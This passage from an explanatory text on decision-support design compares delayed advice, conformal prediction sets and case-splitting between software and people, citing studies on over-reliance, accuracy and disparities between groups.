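| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The delay removed roughly half of the damage that wrong advice did, but it did not make people more accurate overall. The figures imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when correct advice came immediately and about 67% when it came later or on request. They gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the advice was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest. People relied less on the software both when it was wrong and when it was right, as with the hotline flags. When the researchers counted the whole swap, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

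Participants rated the three designs as more complex than immediate advice. They said they would be slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), but the difference was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Across all the designs, people resisted wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. If a bank let its officers switch the delay off, many probably would.

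People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained the most. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy on the whole swap rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier task of spotting the ingredient, both groups improved by about 20 points. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between users. In a bank, an applicant whom the software wrongly marked "refuse" would then have a better chance with an officer who enjoys effortful thinking.

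Miller objects that delaying a recommendation only makes Bluster pause before giving an opinion. The pause can still be useful, since the trauma clinicians who had already made up their minds seem to have treated a recommendation as a prompt to think again. It also lets auditors measure the software's effect on decisions, which they cannot do with a summary or a score. If the officer records her decision before and after seeing the advice, the bank can count how often the software changed her mind about applicants from each group, and how often she had refused them before seeing it. The design does little about a prejudiced first judgement, which she may defend against good advice as readily as against bad.

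### Lists of possible answers

Software can also show a prediction set, which leaves out only the options that score below some minimum. Suppose a council uses software to suggest what help an older person needs, and Mrs Hall's file scores 0.55 for home care, 0.30 for physiotherapy, 0.10 for equipment such as grab rails and 0.05 for a day centre. A verdict would show the care manager only "home care", while a prediction set with a minimum of 0.12 would show "home care or physiotherapy".

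The council sets the minimum in a step called calibration. It takes 99 past files for which it knows the right answer and notes the score the software gives that answer in each. To include the right answer in its lists 90% of the time, it uses the tenth-lowest of those scores as the minimum, here 0.12. Whatever the right answer for Mrs Hall is, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the 99 old scores, and 90 of those positions are above the minimum. Statisticians call the 90% coverage and the method conformal prediction. The guarantee requires new files to resemble the old ones, but it does not require a good model, since a poor one only produces longer lists.

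Coverage is measured against the recorded answers, so if the council's past assessors gave women too little home care, calibration would treat their decisions as correct. The list also doesn't show that home care scored nearly twice as high as physiotherapy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its members is more credible, so it is much less clear how a rational person should use a set than a probability.

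This is a serious limitation for a yes-or-no decision such as a loan. The list can contain "will repay", "will default" or both. If it contains both, the officer learns only that the software could not rule out either outcome, and she has no probability, such as 12%, to compare with her own cut-off.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested the lists on 450 people, who named objects photographed from odd angles, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into types. Some had no help, some got the software's top three answers, and some got prediction sets with the same coverage as the top-three lists. People with prediction sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time, against 55% for those with top-three lists. The sets helped most when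 they contained a single answer, which is when they are most like a verdict. In two of the three tasks, the software alone was more accurate than people using its lists.

People may do even better if they have to choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to sort images into 16 categories. Some could choose only from the list (the prediction set), while others could also pick "Other" and go outside it. Those limited to the list were consistently more accurate. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the software, so those who went outside the list were probably often wrong to do so.

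People who must choose from the list cannot overrule the software on anything it leaves out. If Mrs Hall needs grab rails and the list omits them, the care manager cannot choose them, even if she has visited the house and seen the stairs. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to limit how often a list makes someone fail who would have succeeded alone, but found a trade-off between reducing this harm and improving accuracy.

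### Prediction sets and group disparities

Lists can also help with some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave each of 600 people one of three tasks: guessing someone's job from a photograph shown for one second, guessing it from a short biography, or naming the emotion in an actor's voice. They measured how much the lists raised the odds of a right answer for each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings. The table shows the highest group's figure divided by the lowest's, so 1 means that the lists helped equally.

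| Task and groups | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Giving every group the same coverage, which many researchers had thought fair, made the disparity larger in all three tasks. Suppose the council's software is less accurate for group B. To reach 90% coverage for each group, the council might have to lower the minimum score to 0.04 for group B and could raise it to 0.20 for group A. Mrs Hall's list would still contain home care and physiotherapy if she belonged to group A, but it would contain all four options if she belonged to group B, which would give the care manager no information. In the photograph task, equal coverage widened the gap in average list length between age groups from 0.75 options to 3.16. These lists also seem to have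 made people slightly less accurate about older people than they were without help, though that result was not statistically significant.

The evidence that lists cause disparities is weaker than the evidence that equal coverage makes disparities worse. The table compares the most-helped group with the least-helped, so its figures would be above 1 by chance alone. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making lists equally long for every group instead of equalizing coverage. This fits most of their results, but in the biography task a third method produced lists of almost identical length for men and women, and its ratio was still 1.34.

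### Splitting the cases

Software can decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to people, instead of advising on every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that such a division could improve on radiologists reading everything. Prediction sets are one way to choose the cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' study of list length and accuracy, people working without help also did worse on cases where the software produced long lists, so a long list could mark a case that deserves more of a person's time.

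When people judge their share of the cases without seeing any advice, the software's bias cannot influence them. But somebody has to decide which cases they get, and so which cases receive human attention. Suppose a council has 500 cases from each of two groups and enough staff to judge 200 of them. The software judges 90% of group A cases and 80% of group B cases correctly. The staff, who know group A better, judge 95% and 78% correctly. Sending a group A case to the staff therefore adds 0.05 correct decisions on average, while sending a group B case loses 0.02, so the most accurate split sends the staff 200 group A cases. Accuracy for group A rises to 92%. Accuracy for group B stays at 80%, and no person judges any of its cases, although the software errs twice as often on them.

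A council could instead send staff the cases the software is least confident about. If the software has less information about group B, more of that group's cases will probably go to people. For the applicant, this might mean a second chance or just a longer wait and more questions, depending on who handles the case. Applicants the software is confident but wrong about would not get this review. A handover can also influence the person who receives it, as the hidden predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study seem to have done.

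Attention does not always help the people at greatest risk. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Triage Score* that a bail score predicts what a defendant will do if a judge releases him, but not whether requiring bail would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, some would reoffend only if the judge did not require bail, and some only if she did. Imai and colleagues propose a score that accounts for all four possibilities and assigns a value to each result, including the regret of jailing someone harmless. This could direct bail conditions to the cases where they make a difference. But the score would contain the value judgements that an information-only design leaves to the judge, and she could not replace them with her own.

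### Which biases each design keeps out

| Design | Bias it can reduce | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against a proposal | The software's cut-off and the pull of a single answer | Skewed evidence, and prejudice in which options a person examines |
| Advice after a first judgement | Part of the pull of wrong advice | The rest of that pull, and prejudice in the first judgement |
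| Prediction set that people may leave | The pull of a single answer, when the list has several | Less useful lists for groups the software knows less about, and prejudice in the final choice |
| Prediction set that people must choose from | Prejudiced choices outside the list | Right answers missing from the list, and prejudice in choosing within it |
| Splitting the cases | The software's pull on people who judge their cases alone | Software errors in the cases it decides, prejudice in the others, and the split itself |

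None of these designs corrects label bias. With the cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, evidence for and against enrolling a patient would have reflected her past bills, and delaying the score would not have changed it. A prediction set calibrated on costs could have reached its target coverage while still understating how ill Black patients were.
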